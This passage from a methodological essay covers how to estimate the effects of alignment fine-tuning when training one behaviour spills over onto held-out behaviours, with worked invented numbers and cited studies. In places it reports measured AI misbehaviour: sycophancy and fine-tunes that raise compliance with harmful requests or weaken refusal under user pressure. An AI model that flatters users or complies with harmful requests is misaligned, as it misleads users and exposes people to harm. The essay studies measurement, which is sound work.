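Some pairs of behaviours barely affect each other. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether making a model less sycophantic would also make it refuse more harmful requests. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In a second version, they also added a direction associated with sycophancy to the model's activations during training. Because the direction produced some of the sycophancy, the parameters had less of it to learn, and the model was less sycophantic than in the first version once they removed the direction.

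In the largest model, this version produced 62.0 percent less sycophancy than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and 2.1 percent more refusal. In percentage points, sycophancy fell by 53.5 and refusal rose by 1.7, about 3 percent of the change in sycophancy. These figures compare two fine-tuned models, so they don't measure how far the model had moved from its untrained state. The rise in refusal may be unrelated to sycophancy, since adding randomly chosen directions sometimes raised refusal just as much. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal by 7.1.

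Whether refusal is a clean control for sycophancy training depends on whether the test requests give sycophancy a chance to affect the answer. Plain harmful requests mostly do not, and on these refusal looks like a reasonable control, at least in the largest model. Wang and colleagues also gave the models the same 296 requests with a few sentences of pressure attached, in which the user appeals to trust or threatens to be disappointed. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers lowered refusal of these pressured requests by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest, compared with the base models. Using the added direction at a higher strength recovered 26.4 points in the largest model, nearly five times its gain on the plain requests.

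### Why signed averages mislead

A team with several held-out behaviours will want one number for how much they moved. The obvious choice, the average change, can be close to zero when every behaviour has moved a long way. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, use a measure that avoids this. They study steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs and leaves the parameters alone, so their results are not estimates of spillover from training. Their measure works for both. They call the side effects *entanglement* and compute

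entanglement = √[ (1/m) Σ (y_after − y_before)² ],

where the sum runs over the m test datasets outside the area they meant to change. Squaring removes the signs and gives large changes extra weight. Unlike Domingues and colleagues, they do not divide by the room each score has left, because a one-point change from 99 percent would then count as much as a hundred-point change from zero.

In one of their results, steering models to invent fewer facts also shifted the models' political answers, by as much as 25 points to the right in one case and 28 points to the left in another. The signs matter because these two shifts nearly cancel when averaged, leaving 1.5 points to the left, while their root mean square, the formula above, is 26.5 points.

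The same cancellation happens within one fine-tune. The four cells for cooperation in Hunter and colleagues' matrix are +0.84, +0.62, −0.52 and −0.52. Their average is +0.11 and their root mean square is 0.64. The average also depends on how one scores each trait. If the first cell recorded refusal of harmful requests instead of compliance, it would be −0.84 and the average would be −0.32, although the model would be the same. The root mean square would not change.

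The signed average is still useful when a team pools its held-out behaviours into one control. The average spillover is then exactly the bias in the team's estimate, so opposite changes cancel. With these four traits as the control, the error would be only 0.11. That would be a lucky choice of traits, since leaving out agreeableness would raise the error to 0.31. A pooled control that hardly moves also doesn't show that training left each behaviour unchanged, so the team could not safely use any one of them alone.

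### Choosing a held-out behaviour

Clean controls probably exist for most fine-tunes. The best evidence again comes from steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effects on 67. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. In the rest, any effect was too small for the experiment to detect reliably (below about 0.1 on a four-point scale). Some steering targets left more candidate controls than others. In one model, steering towards taking initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards spotting harmful intent changed 9.

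It is hard to know which behaviours are clean. Testing a pair in reverse won't reliably identify them, because steering is as asymmetric as training. In 18 to 26 percent of the pairs where Ong and colleagues found an effect both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

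Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Refusal of harmful requests stayed about the same, as did scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that one small model dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A team that held out refusal would have seen only a narrow change in style, while one that held out factual accuracy, which sounds just as remote from tone of voice, would have had a contaminated control. "Knowledge" is also too broad a label here, because errors on the factual questions rose even though scores on the standard knowledge test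 barely changed in most of the models.

Ibrahim and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had more than one fine-tuned model. They trained two of the models again on the same conversations in a cold style, and errors ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than in the originals. This ruled out both fine-tuning in general and the conversations themselves as the cause of the extra errors, which comparing held-out behaviours within the warm model alone could not have done.

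The smaller the effect being measured, the less a control behaviour can be allowed to move. A 1.7-point change in refusal hardly matters beside a 53.5-point change in sycophancy, but it would be a third of a 5-point effect. Many alignment fine-tunes target faults that are already rare, so their effects are likely to be small. A team should therefore judge a possible control by its spillover relative to the expected effect, measured with the same starting model, training data, length of training and test questions it plans to use. Evidence from another model with the same behaviours is weaker. According to *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), training on documents can create links between behaviours that show up only when someone later fine-tunes the model on one of them. A held-out behaviour that stayed still in last year's model may therefore move with the trained one in this year's, even if the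 new model's scores before fine-tuning show no sign of a link.

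## What the usual comparisons estimate, and how far they miss

How much a contaminated control matters depends on which quantity the team wants to estimate, because the same comparison of trained with held-out behaviours can be close to one quantity and far from another. An invented example, used here and in later sections, gives each quantity a definite value.

### An invented example with eight behaviours

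A team measures how well its model avoids eight faults, each on a 100-point scale where higher is better. The faults fall into two *behaviour families*, groups of behaviours expected to affect one another more than they affect behaviours outside the group. The deference family consists of agreeing with false claims, dropping correct answers under pressure, praising weak work and hiding disagreement. The fabrication family consists of inventing citations, inventing quotations, overstating confidence and falsely claiming to have checked things.

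Four invented rules determine how many points each behaviour gains from a run:

- 20 points if the team trains that behaviour
- 2 points for every other trained behaviour in its family
- 0.5 points for every trained behaviour in the other family
- 3 points if any fine-tuning takes place at all

Everything except the 20 points is spillover. The last 3 points are *drift*, the change that appears whatever behaviour the team trains. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, drift moved the chat model Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base model.

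The team trains two behaviours in each family and holds out the other two. The gains are:

- trained behaviours: 20 + 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 26
- held-out behaviours: 0 + 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 8

The team subtracts 8 from 26 and reports an effect of 18. But none of the eight scores would have changed without the fine-tune, so it improved the trained behaviours by 26 points. The estimate is 8 points too low because the fine-tune also raised the control scores.

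### Four quantities and the decisions they serve

The list z₋ᵢ contains the behaviours other than i that the team trains, and Y_i(1; z₋ᵢ) is the score of behaviour i when the team trains it along with them. The values in the table come from the invented example.

| Quantity | Definition | Invented value | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-training effect | Y_i(1; z₋ᵢ) − Y_i(0; z₋ᵢ) | 20 | Whether to include the data for one behaviour, given the rest |
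| Spillover effect on a held-out behaviour | Y_i(0; z₋ᵢ) − Y_i(nothing trained) | 8 | Whether a behaviour left out of training needs attention |
| Effect of the fine-tune as run | Y_i(z) − Y_i(nothing trained) | 26 if trained, 8 if held out | Whether to release the fine-tuned model or keep the original |
| Full effect | Average of Y_i(everything trained) − Y_i(nothing trained) | 31 | Whether to extend the training to all eight behaviours |

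Butts (2021), in the economics paper *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, draws a similar distinction for policies that affect neighbouring areas. A local policymaker wants to know the effect of adopting the policy in one area while all the others stay as they are. This corresponds to the own-training effect, which matters to an engineer who maintains the data for one behaviour. A national policymaker wants to know the effect of the whole programme on the areas that received it. This corresponds to the effect of the fine-tune as run on the trained behaviours, which matters to whoever decides on the release.

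The figure of 18 is a poor summary for the release decision. It understates the gain on the trained behaviours by 8 points, because it subtracts the real gain of 8 on the held-out ones as if that were measurement error. The average gain over all eight behaviours is 17, which is close to 18 only by coincidence.

The figure of 18 is even further from the full effect. If the team trained all eight behaviours, each would gain 20 + 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 31 points. That run would leave no held-out behaviours for comparison, so the team might use the 18 from the smaller run as its forecast, which would be 13 points too low. A larger sample would not necessarily help. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, note that under the conditions they study, no estimator of the effect of treating every unit rather than none is guaranteed to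 approach the true value as the number of units grows.

The own-training effect can also depend on which other behaviours the team trains. With eight behaviours, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible lists z₋ᵢ of other trained behaviours, and each could give a different effect. In the invented example, the effect is 20 points for 127 of these lists. It is 23 points for the empty list, because training the one behaviour then also causes the 3 points of drift.

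### Why 18 is also not the own-training effect

Subtracting the controls gives an estimate 2 points below the own-training effect of 20, because the two groups receive different amounts of spillover. A held-out behaviour has two trained neighbours in its family, while a trained behaviour has only one, since it cannot be its own neighbour. The team should have subtracted the 6 points of spillover that the trained behaviours received, but it subtracted the 8 that the held-out ones received.

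The 18 does measure a narrower effect, that of training one behaviour in place of another in its family. Suppose the team can train only two behaviours per family and replaces "dropping correct answers" with "praising weak work". The gain for "praising weak work" then rises from 8 to 26, an increase of 18.

Vaccine researchers define their "direct effect" in much the same way. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* gives Hudgens and Halloran's definitions, in which the direct effect compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people while the proportion vaccinated stays fixed. The total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect on the unvaccinated. In the invented example, that sum is 18 + 8 = 26. If the list of other trained behaviours is held fixed instead of the proportion, the same 26 points split into 20 + 6. Two teams could therefore report "direct effects"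 for the same run that differ by 2 points, and both be correct.

Sävje and colleagues make this distinction precise. Their *expected average treatment effect* is the effect of changing one unit's treatment while leaving all the others alone, averaged over the assignments the experiment could have produced. Their *average distributional shift effect* is a unit's expected outcome when treated minus its expected outcome when untreated. These differ whenever one unit's treatment carries information about the others. If the team always trains two behaviours per family, then knowing that one is trained tells you that only one of its three neighbours is.

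Tossing a separate coin for each behaviour would remove that information, and *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) points out that the two effects then coincide. The team would need many runs to compare each behaviour's average gain when trained with its average gain when held out. In the invented example, this comparison gives almost exactly 20.

Choosing the trained behaviours by coin toss does not solve the problem within a single run, because a held-out behaviour always has one more trained companion than a trained behaviour does. Seven trained companions would together add 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 points, an average of 8/7 each. Comparing the two groups within each run, and averaging over runs that contain both, would therefore give about 20 − 8/7 = 18.9 points.

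This gap would shrink if there were many behaviours and each affected only a few others. Sävje and colleagues prove that, in a large sample with limited interference, ordinary estimators come close to the expected average treatment effect even if the researcher wrongly assumes no interference. An alignment evaluation is a bad candidate for this result because it has few behaviours, all connected through the shared parameters, and Sävje and colleagues' measure of interference counts every effect of one unit on another, however small. Even where the result applies, it concerns the own-training effect, while a release decision depends on the effect of the fine-tune as run.

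### Why a pre-test does not remove the bias

The simplest analysis compares trained and held-out behaviours after the run. A more careful one also measures both groups before the run and compares their changes, which economists call *difference-in-differences*. To see what each one estimates, use these symbols for averages over a group:

- B_T and B_C are the scores of the trained behaviours and the controls before the run.
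- m_T and m_C are the changes that would have appeared without any fine-tuning, for example because of a new grader.
- E is the effect of the fine-tune as run on the trained behaviours.
- S is the spillover onto the controls.

After the run, the trained behaviours score B_T + m_T + E and the controls score B_C + m_C + S. Subtracting gives

simple difference = (B_T − B_C) + (m_T − m_C) + E − S.

Subtracting the earlier scores as well removes the first bracket:

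difference-in-differences = (m_T − m_C) + E − S.

The second bracket is zero if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the fine-tune (the *parallel-trends* assumption), which leaves E − S. Butts proves more generally that, even when parallel trends hold exactly, difference-in-differences equals the total effect minus the average spillover onto the untreated units.

Now give the behaviours in the example some invented starting scores, and suppose that a new grader adds 4 points to every score.

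| Invented scores | Before | After, without the fine-tune | After, with the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviours | 40 | 44 | 70 |
| Held-out behaviours | 55 | 59 | 67 |

The simple difference is 70 − 67 = 3, which is too low mostly because the held-out behaviours started 15 points higher. Difference-in-differences gives 30 − 12 = 18, which corrects for the starting gap and the new grader but still misses the true effect of 26 by the same 8 points as before. Parallel trends hold exactly here, since both groups gain 4 points in the middle column, but the team does not observe that column unless it retests the original model with the new grader. Difference-in-differences instead subtracts the held-out change of 12, which includes 8 points of spillover.

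More measurements before training would not reveal the problem. If the team had measured all eight behaviours ten times before the run, the behaviours might have moved in parallel every time, because spillover begins only when training does. Adding test questions would not correct the estimate of 18 either. It would only make the team more certain of it.

As an estimate of the own-training effect, difference-in-differences is biased by R − S, where R is the spillover that the trained behaviours would have received if each had been held out while the other training stayed the same. This is because E equals the own-training effect plus R, and difference-in-differences subtracts S from E. In the invented numbers, the estimate is 20 + 6 − 8 = 18. Drift adds 3 points to both R and S, so it cancels out of this estimate, but the same 3 points do bias the estimate of the effect of the fine-tune as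 run.

A school-attendance programme in Bogotá shows how badly this can go in practice. Researchers assigned cash transfers at random to individual children, some of whom had siblings in the study. Vazquez-Bare (2017), in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments*, re-analysed the 168 households with three registered children. Attendance was only 0.6 percentage points higher among treated children than among untreated ones, so the programme appeared to do nothing. But compared with children in households where nobody received a transfer, the estimated gains were large:

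| Treated siblings | Gain for a treated child | Gain for an untreated child |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | – |
| One | 12.3 | 14.6 |
| Two | 11.3 | 14.0 |

The untreated children made poor controls because most of them had a treated sibling and gained about as much as the treated children. The effect of treating one child can also depend on whether others are treated. In the table, giving a transfer to a child with no treated siblings raised attendance by 16.4 points, while giving one to a child who already had a treated sibling changed it by 12.3 − 14.6 = −2.3 points. The exact sizes are uncertain because the sample is small, and the 16.4-point gain has a standard error of 6.6 points.

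### Spillover in the opposite direction

When spillover has the opposite sign to the effect, the comparison overestimates the effect. Suppose all the spillover in the invented example is harmful, so the 2, 0.5 and 3 points become losses. The trained behaviours now gain 20 − 2 − 1 − 3 = 14, and the held-out ones lose 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. Subtracting the held-out loss adds 8 points to the estimate, so the team reports 14 − (−8) = 22, over 50% more than the true improvement of 14.

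The comparison can also make a harmful fine-tune look beneficial. If the training data were useless, the 20 points would vanish, the trained behaviours would lose 6 points and the held-out ones would lose 8. The team would report a 2-point improvement even though all eight behaviours got worse. Sävje and colleagues note that, in general, the average distributional shift effect can differ from zero even when no unit's own treatment affects its outcome.

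The median spillover ratio of 0.27 from *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* can't reliably correct the bias, because it gives the size of the spillover but not its direction. If controls typically move 27 percent as far as the trained behaviour, and in the same direction, dividing the estimate by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 should roughly restore the true effect. This works fairly well in the original example, where it turns 18 into 24.7. In the version with harmful spillover, it turns 22 into 30.1, when the true effect is 14.

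The ratio also comes from runs that each trained a single trait, and spillover from several trained behaviours can add up. If the team in the example trained only one behaviour, the other seven would gain 4.1 points on average, or 18 percent of the trained behaviour's 23-point gain. With four trained behaviours, the ratio is 8/26, or 31 percent. Spillover from the same fine-tune in other models is a better guide. It had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the spillover in the model of interest, but this shows only that the ordering is similar, and a team needs the size of the spillover in points to correct an estimate.

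### The precedent of memorisation

Researchers have used difference-in-differences inside a single training run before, to study how language models memorise their training data. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorisation as the effect of training on a passage on the model's ability to predict that passage. Their outcome is the log-probability that the model assigns to the passage. For passages used at training step g, they estimate the memorisation that remains at a later step c as

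(trained passages at c − trained passages at g − 1) − (validation passages at c − validation passages at g − 1),

where each term is an average and the model never trains on the validation passages.

The difference-in-differences estimate requires parallel trends and *no anticipation*, meaning that a passage has no effect before the model trains on it. Lesci and colleagues prefer this method to a simple difference at step c, which requires the trained and validation passages to come from the same distribution. That assumption can fail if, for example, developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap between the two sets and usually gives less noisy estimates.

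They applied it to Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training passages, 2,000 validation passages and 96 points in training. Larger models memorised more and for longer. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the earlier passages and remembered the most recent ones best.

In this work's notation, each passage's outcome depends only on when the model trained on that passage. This rules out interference before the parallel-trends assumption is introduced. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), which estimates how giving documents extra weight in training affects their memorisation, explicitly requires that there be no interference and no spillover.

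Taken literally, this is false for any language model that learns. Validation passages become easier to predict during training because of large spillover from everything else the model reads. The method can still work because it is meant to estimate the own-training effect, which excludes whatever a passage gains from the rest of the data. A validation passage gains almost as much from that data as a trained one does, since their exposure differs by one passage out of roughly a hundred million. R and S are therefore nearly equal.

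An alignment team that adopts this design loses that advantage, because adding or removing one behaviour can noticeably change the spillover, as with the 6 and 8 points in the invented example. The team may also estimate the wrong quantity. A team deciding whether to release a model wants its estimate to include the spillover onto the trained behaviours, but difference-in-differences subtracts it.

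Speck and Shepard (2026) avoided the need for validation passages in *Learned, Then Lost* by measuring the effect of one passage directly. They trained 32 small models in matched sets that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when they replaced one row of the training batch, using a different passage in different copies. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than matched models that had seen another one, by about 0.04 nats (a unit of log-probability), with all eight random seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no difference, although their test could have missed a small remaining effect. This agrees with the finding of Lesci and colleagues that models forget much of what they read early on.

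### When subtracting an untrained behaviour works

Two small cases in O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2025), *Local Interference*, show what makes a subtraction valid or invalid. Each case has three units, and only units 1 and 2 receive treatment. The aim is to find α, the effect of unit 1's treatment on unit 1.

In the solvable case, unit 2's treatment spills over onto units 1 and 3 by the same amount, β, and unit 1's treatment affects nobody else:

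- Y₁ = α + β
- Y₃ = β
- Y₁ − Y₃ = α

In the unsolvable case, unit 1's treatment also affects unit 3, by an amount δ:

- Y₁ = α + β
- Y₃ = β + δ
- Y₁ − Y₃ = α − δ

With invented values α = 20 and β = δ = 2, the subtraction gives 22 − 2 = 20 in the solvable case but 22 − 4 = 18 in the unsolvable one, the same error as in the eight-behaviour example. The error can't be detected from the subtraction alone, because the result is also 18 when α = 18 and δ = 0, or when α = 10 and δ = −8.

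O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee call the missing condition *overlap*. At each level of interference that occurs, there must be some chance of finding both treated and untreated units. Units 1 and 3 both receive β in the solvable case, but no untreated unit receives β alone in the unsolvable one. Overlap is hard to achieve within one fine-tune because a held-out behaviour always has one more trained companion than a trained behaviour does. The two groups can receive equal spillover only if the extra companion has no effect on the held-out behaviour or other differences happen to offset it.

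Overlap alone is not enough. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee prove that subtraction recovers the own-treatment effect if that effect and the interference add together, and that without this condition the data may not determine the effect. The eight-behaviour example is additive by construction, but the Bogotá estimates are far from additive, since having a treated sibling raised attendance by 14.6 points for an untreated child and lowered it by 4.1 for a treated one. Alignment scores could easily be non-additive too, because if training one behaviour brings a related one to 98 percent, training the related one directly can add at most 2 points.

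Even in the solvable case, subtraction gives α, while the effect of the fine-tune as run is α + β. To estimate that effect, a team needs a control with no spillover. Butts shows that this is possible if spillovers are *local*, meaning that units beyond some distance from any treated unit are unaffected. Researchers can then use only the distant units as controls, without knowing exactly how the spillover spreads.

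The choice of control group can decide a study's result. Butts discusses two evaluations of Empowerment Zones, a US programme of incentives for businesses in poor neighbourhoods. One used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone as controls and found no significant effect. The other used areas that had applied and been rejected, which were typically far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Benefits that spilled over the zone boundaries would explain the disagreement. However, distant areas are less likely to share the treated areas' trend.

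Suppose the team in the invented example trains two behaviours in the deference family and none in the fabrication family. The trained behaviours gain 25 points, their held-out neighbours gain 7 and the fabrication behaviours gain 4. Using the more distant fabrication family as the control raises the estimate from 18 to 21 points, which removes some of the bias. The remaining bias of 4 points consists of 1 point of spillover between families and 3 of drift. No choice of held-out behaviours can remove the drift, because it affects every behaviour in the model.

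## Comparing separately trained models

A team can avoid contaminated controls by comparing its fine-tuned model with another copy of the same starting model. Spillover occurs through a model's parameters, and each copy has its own, so training one copy cannot change the other's scores. The team measures the same behaviour in both models instead of comparing a trained behaviour with a held-out one in a single model.

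In the invented example, the team can also run its new grader on the original model, which scores 44 on the trained behaviours and 59 on the held-out ones. The fine-tuned model scores 70 and 67, so the effects of this fine-tuning run are exactly 26 and 8 points. The team no longer has to assume parallel trends, because it has measured the scores it previously had to guess.

The experimental unit is now the training run, so the no-interference assumption requires only that a behaviour's score does not depend on what the team trained in other runs. The score may depend in any way on what else the team trained in the same run. But eight behaviours measured in one fine-tuned model are eight outcomes of a single treated unit, so the sample is much smaller than it looks. Two runs of the same recipe can also turn out differently. The ideal experiment of König and colleagues averages over many runs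 of each recipe, which a single pair of runs cannot do.

### What can still link runs

Runs can affect one another if the model from one run writes training data for the next, or if a team adjusts one run after seeing the scores of another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five AI agents search for fine-tuning methods that reduce faults such as sycophancy. The agents shared their code and results on a forum. In one test, with only one search per condition, the best method closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score when the agents could see one another's results, and 17.1 percent when they could not. If the forum does help, each fine-tune depends on earlier ones, so the independent unit is the whole search.

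Runs can also share an error without affecting one another. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies how traits pass from a teacher model to a student through teacher-generated data. It reports five fine-tuning runs per condition, each with a different random seed, which sets choices such as the order of the examples. But all five use the same generated dataset, so they share any quirks in it. The variation between them measures how much the result depends on the seed, but not how much it would change with newly generated data.

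The starting model is another shared component. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares models pretrained with different seeds and then fine-tuned several times each. In one set of seven, the pretraining seed explained 89.9 percent of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalized. The seven were chosen to cover the whole range of outcomes, which inflates the figure, but the pretraining seed also mattered more than the fine-tuning seed among 43 chosen at random. A team that wants to recommend its method to others therefore needs several starting models, while a team deciding whether to release one particular model can ignore this variation because it will only fine-tune that model.

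### Three controls

The control can be the untouched model, a *neutral fine-tune* of similar size on data meant to teach no particular behaviour, or the same recipe without the data of interest. In the example, the neutral fine-tune produces only the 3 points of drift. For the third control, suppose the team repeats its run without the data for "dropping correct answers".

| Control | What the comparison estimates | Invented result |
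|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | The whole effect of the fine-tune as run | 26 for trained behaviours, 8 for held-out ones |
| Neutral fine-tune | The effect of what the data teach, without drift | 23 for trained behaviours, 5 for held-out ones |
| Same recipe without one behaviour's data | The effect of adding those data to the rest | 20 for that behaviour, 2 for others in its family, 0.5 for the other family |

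The untouched model is the right control for a release decision, because users would experience the drift along with the other effects of training. The neutral fine-tune is better for judging whether the alignment data caused any improvement. It is also the right control for a release decision if the developer will fine-tune the model on something in any case.

Leaving out one behaviour's data lets the team estimate that behaviour's own-training effect, which no comparison within the run could recover, but it also shortens the run. If the team replaces the missing data with neutral examples, it estimates the effect of using the behaviour's data instead of those examples. Without replacements, it estimates the effect of adding the data, including any effect of the extra training steps. The two estimates are equal in the invented example only because drift there does not depend on the length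 of training.

Speck and Shepard found that an untouched control can be misleading when the question is about content. They inserted a row of 1,024 word-pieces into a training batch, but only 194 of them made up the passage under study. The whole row separated a treated model's training data from its untouched twin's, while only those 194 word-pieces separated it from the data of a model given another passage. At the end of training, the largest gap between a treated model and its twin was 0.052 nats, on a passage the treated model had never seen, and it had the same sign with all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this gap to drift shared by all the treated runs, which cancels out in a comparison between models that received different passages.

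Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of neutral run, because the model learns from rewards as well as from examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and used a control run with random rewards. With real rewards, the share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24 to 2.5 percent. With random rewards it stayed flat, so the improvement came from the real rewards, not the extra training.

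### Training on nothing in particular

The invented neutral fine-tune removes exactly the drift, but an experiment in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* suggests that a real one may not. Hunter and colleagues built three datasets in the same way as their trait datasets but without a target trait, and fine-tuned each of their three models on each dataset. They compared the resulting shifts with the drift, calculated as the average spillover onto a trait from training on all the others. Across the 24 traits and three models, the shifts and the drift had a correlation of 0.46.

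The neutral shifts were much smaller than the drift. These are some of the largest shifts in Qwen3.5-9B, in the standard deviations that the spillover matrix uses:

| Trait | Drift | Neutral fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

On these traits, subtracting the neutral run would have removed between a fifth and a third of the drift. If the neutral run in the invented example produced only 1 of the 3 points, the team would report 25 and 7 instead of 23 and 5. Instead of the neutral run, a team could subtract the average of several fine-tunes aimed at other behaviours. In Hunter and colleagues' data, this average predicted the spillover from a new fine-tune better than the neutral shifts did (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.34). But the average includes real spillover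 from those other behaviours, so subtracting it can remove part of the effect the team wants to measure.

Qwen3.5-9B drifted strongly towards its base model, the version before its training as an assistant. Across traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat models' scores. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities subtract the chat model's original score, so an error in that score shifts both in the same direction. After Hunter and colleagues controlled for the original score, the correlation was still 0.72, which supports their suggestion that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the assistant's character. Their earlier experiment on another Qwen model also supports this suggestion. They measured how each of 24 fine-tunes had shifted the model's activations on neutral prompts, and a single shared direction accounted for about half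 the length of each shift.

Which model writes the neutral answers also matters. In another early experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models, which were not asked to show any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 with Qwen3-8B and 0.71 with GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38, no better than chance, with Nemotron.

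Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used an even more neutral source of answers, the model itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of harmless general questions, once with human-written answers and once with answers the model had generated. Training on the human-written answers made the model comply with far more harmful requests. Training on its own answers had little lasting effect, and with one of the question sets it made the model slightly safer after the first pass through the data.

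Both versions contain only harmless answers, so a team could call either one neutral, but the two would give very different estimates. The model's own answers control well for the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as the added parameters and the number of steps, but poorly for the effect of learning from text the model didn't write. If another model wrote the alignment data, that model should also write the neutral data, in the same format and at similar length.

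### How many runs

Each run gives somewhat different scores even when only the seed changes. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate this variation from the noise due to a limited number of test items. With n runs in each of two groups, or *arms*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(2(σ² + v)/n),

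where σ is the standard deviation between runs and v is the variance from the test items. More prompts reduce v but leave σ unchanged. The next table uses an invented σ of 3 points. It assumes pass-or-fail prompts that the model passes half the time, with a fresh sample of prompts for every run.

| Runs per arm | Prompts per run | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.6 |
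| 3 | unlimited | 2.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.1 |
| 10 | unlimited | 1.3 |

Ten runs with 200 prompts each give a more precise estimate than three runs with unlimited prompts. Most teams test every run on the same prompts, so the estimate applies only to those prompts. Knopov and Shvai point out that extra runs cannot show whether one method merely happens to suit that test set.

Three runs per arm are more than enough to detect the 23-point gain on the trained behaviours. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 5-point gain on the held-out behaviours would run from about −2 to 12 even with unlimited prompts, so the team could not tell whether there was any spillover. Ten runs per arm would narrow it to between 2 and 8. Comparing against the untouched model gives a smaller standard error of σ/√n, or 1.7 points with three runs and 0.9 with ten, because that model is fixed and adds no training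 noise.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of size Δ at the 5 percent level:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)² runs per arm.

If σ is 3 points, the team would need 8 runs per arm to detect the 5-point gain, 21 to detect the 3-point drift by comparing neutral fine-tunes with another trained arm, and 48 to detect the 2-point spillover between neighbours. The formula treats σ as known, so small experiments need slightly more runs.

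A non-significant difference is not enough to show that a behaviour stayed the same. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing in advance the largest change that would not matter, then checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within that margin. In the example, even with ten runs per arm and an estimated change of exactly zero, the interval would be ±2.3 points. They also applied this test to an earlier comparison of two image-model training methods, which had two runs per method. Even if the methods had been identical, the study would have had about a 3 percent chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80 percent would have required 12 runs per method.

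### How much alignment scores vary between seeds

An invented σ of 3 points is realistic for some alignment scores. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tune with five seeds and tested the models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. A 9-point range over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, although some of that comes from random sampling of the answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, while others hardly changed.

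The variation can differ greatly between scores from the same runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Greek model three times, changing only the seed:

| Seed | Accuracy | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% |

All three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek. One run per arm would have been enough to study the language of reasoning, but nowhere near enough to study whether the model follows format instructions. Two of the accuracy scores nearly agree and the third is far lower, which does not look like a bell curve. A team with two runs could easily have concluded that training noise was negligible.

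*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports similar differences for speech models. Detecting the same change in one fairness measure would take about 5 seeds when comparing ethnic groups but 94 when comparing accents, which the paper considers more than anyone will train. These estimates come from six seeds and are accurate only to an order of magnitude. A team should therefore estimate σ separately for each behaviour, using pilot runs of its own recipe.

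Researchers sometimes sample answers repeatedly from one trained model instead of retraining it. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a way to make models both safe and helpful, reports five such rounds because retraining every model was too expensive. The results varied by a few points. This shows how much the sampling of answers matters, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot replace training with several seeds.

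### Paired runs

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The team gives a treated run and its control the same seed, so both see the shared data in the same order, and analyses the difference within each pair. If the scores in a pair have correlation ρ, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error with ten pairs from 1.3 points to 0.9.

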